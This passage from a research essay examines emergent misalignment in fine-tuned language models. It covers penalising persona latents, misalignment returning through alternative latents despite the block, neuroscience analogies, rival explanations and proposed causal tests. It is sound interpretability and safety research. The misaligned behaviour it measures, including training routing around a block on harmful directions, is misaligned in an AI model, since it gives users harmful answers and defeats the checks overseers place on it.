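where $z_k$ is its value in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its value in the original model on the same text. If the original value is 2, a rise to 3.5 costs $2.25\lambda$, and a fall to 1.5 costs nothing. For latents that fall during misalignment, the two values swap places.

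Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on prompts that were not used to choose the latents. The rate was 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little change in coherence.

The model still learned to give bad financial advice, whereas the model in Nadaf's subspace experiment did not. Across six other subjects, an intermediate penalty on the same 20 latents cut misalignment by an average of 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and weakened the trained behaviour by about 4%.

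Penalising 20 random latents had no effect on misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 latents, but penalising only the last three of those 13 did little. These results fit a persona spread over many directions better than one carried by a single latent.

All of these results come from one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, it was back to about 32% after two passes, although the penalty had stayed close to zero throughout, which means the blocked latents had barely moved in the harmful direction.

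Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how misalignment returned despite the block. It still returned when they froze the later layers, so those layers had not simply learned to work around the block. They then replaced the newest token's activation at the penalised layer with the original model's at each step of writing an answer. This eliminated misalignment, so its cause was passing through that layer. They searched the layer again and found 20 more latents that could induce or reduce misalignment, though on average only about 60% as strongly as the first set. Penalising all 100 latents, old and new, kept misalignment consistently lower.

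The return of misalignment shows that the 20 latents are not necessary for it, but an ordinary misaligned model may still use them. They may be the easiest route to misalignment, which training takes unless it is blocked. It is also unclear whether the second route leads to the same character, because the experiment compared rates of misalignment and not the kinds of answers.

### Stimulating and silencing the brain

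Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because stimulating the brain can produce an experience without showing what the brain normally uses to produce it. In 2017, Schalk and colleagues reported that electrical stimulation of face areas made a patient see faces on other objects. But the current affects many cells at once, in a pattern no real face would cause, and the result doesn't identify a unit for faces, let alone for one person.

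Silencing cells can show that they aren't essential to a behavior, even when recordings suggest they are. In 2016, Katz and colleagues silenced cells whose firing closely followed monkeys' decisions, and the monkeys' choices barely changed.

However, a normal choice after silencing doesn't prove that the cells played no part in choices before it. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, four monkeys judged either the direction of moving dots or which of two flashes came first. Silencing a part of the parietal cortex that is active while monkeys plan eye movements impaired their decisions, but the animals then compensated on two time scales. The effect of silencing also depends on the task. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes earlier work in which silencing a region that plans reaches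 affected only free choices that the animals made with a hand.

A language model's weights don't change while it answers, so it cannot gradually learn to compensate for an ablation. Later layers can still make up for the missing signal within a single answer if other directions carry the same information. With further training, the model can gradually learn to compensate, and the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* looks like an example of this.

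Silencing experiments are most convincing when researchers predict a particular change. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tests whether the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, detects when the evidence for a choice is strong enough. If it does, silencing one side should act like raising the threshold for choices towards one target while leaving the other target's threshold alone. The fitted threshold for the affected target rose by 31.9%, and the researchers ran sham injections for comparison. Researchers studying personas could likewise predict which of a villain's habits should weaken when they silence a latent, and which should not.

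### Misalignment without a persona

Steering results are also less persuasive if something other than a character explains why fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour. In Minegishi and colleagues' account, described earlier, the cause is overlap between features. If the direction that training strengthens has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to a toxic direction, adding 10 units of the first also adds 3 units along the second.

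The overlap account predicts that misalignment should depend on the angle between the two directions, even when the training answers suit a decent character. Accurate replies to a toxicologist about poisons might activate features close to toxic ones. If training on those replies caused misalignment, overlap would explain it better than character would. Conversely, training on answers that reveal a bad character but activate distant features should cause little misalignment. The two accounts may not be fully separate, though, since the directions may be close because villains in the pre-training text combined the properties they represent.

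Wyse and colleagues proposed in 2025 that misaligned models have become more sensitive to cues in their prompts. If so, these models should also overreact to harmless cues. They might, for example, abandon a correct fact more readily when the user disagrees. A strengthened villain persona should instead produce bad behavior even across prompts that don't encourage it. Li and colleagues found that misaligned models behave worse on prompts resembling their training data, which fits the cue-sensitivity account fairly well. This finding doesn't rule out personas, because a prompt can also affect which character the model plays.

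A third explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one subject if training also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour elsewhere. But the general solution achieves a lower loss and is more robust to disturbances. If this explanation is right, anything that makes the narrow solution easier to learn should keep the behaviour narrow, whether or not it affects a villain latent. The explanation leaves open why the general solution is easier to learn. One possible reason is that the model already learned a villain persona in pre-training.

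Some of the evidence may also come from accidental features of the data. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restore a misaligned model's alignment, which makes sense if training only has to bring back the usual assistant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found similarly quick recoveries, but traced them largely to differences in answer length. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. These findings don't overturn Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, which came from a different experiment, but they are a good reason to match answer lengths before attributing quick recovery to a persona.

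### A test of reliance

The decisive experiment would undo only what fine-tuning did to the persona latents. As the misaligned model writes, researchers would run the original model on the same text and set each chosen latent back to its original value:

$$h' = h - \sum_k \left(a_k - a_k^{\text{orig}}\right) d_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $a_k^{\text{orig}}$ are the latent's values in the two models, and $d_k$ is its decoder vector. This method doesn't require choosing a steering strength. If misalignment is 0% in the original model, 40% after fine-tuning and 30% after this reset, the latents account for a quarter of the effect. Researchers should reset the latents both one at a time and together, because two latents that can substitute for each other will each look unimportant when reset alone. They should also add the changes that fine-tuning caused in these latents to the original model and measure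 how much misalignment results.

One of two essential controls is to reset random latents, matched for how often they are active and how much the reset changes the activation. This shows what any disturbance of that size would do.

A fair control has to go through the same selection as the persona latents. Researchers could make 1,000 random mixtures of the candidate latents' decoder vectors, steer with each, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment. If undoing the fine-tuning's changes along those ten mixtures reduces misalignment as much as resetting the ten best latents does, the individual latents have no special role, even if the subspace spanned by the candidates' decoder vectors is important.

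The latents should also predict the behaviour of fine-tuned models that weren't used to find them. Predicting a single misalignment rate is not enough, because models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets.

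A prediction for each behaviour $b$ needs no fitting to the new models:

$$\text{predicted change in } b = \sum_k r_k\, s_{kb}$$

The rise $r_k$ is how far latent $k$ moved during the new fine-tune. The effect $s_{kb}$ is how much behaviour $b$ changes per unit of that latent, measured beforehand by gently steering the original model. If one latent rises by 2 units and adds 1.5 percentage points of deception per unit, and another rises by 1 unit and adds 4 points per unit, deception is predicted to rise by 7 points. Threshold effects could make this sum inaccurate, so researchers should first check it on fine-tunes they have already studied.

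Researchers should test the rival accounts on the same models by predicting behaviour from the overlap between features, the similarity of each test prompt to the training data, or the model's sensitivity to harmless cues. Persona latents would have to predict behaviours absent from the training data more accurately than these measures do. If feature overlap predicted the eight behaviours just as well, the latents could still serve as a warning signal, but there would be no need to suppose that the model had taken on a character.
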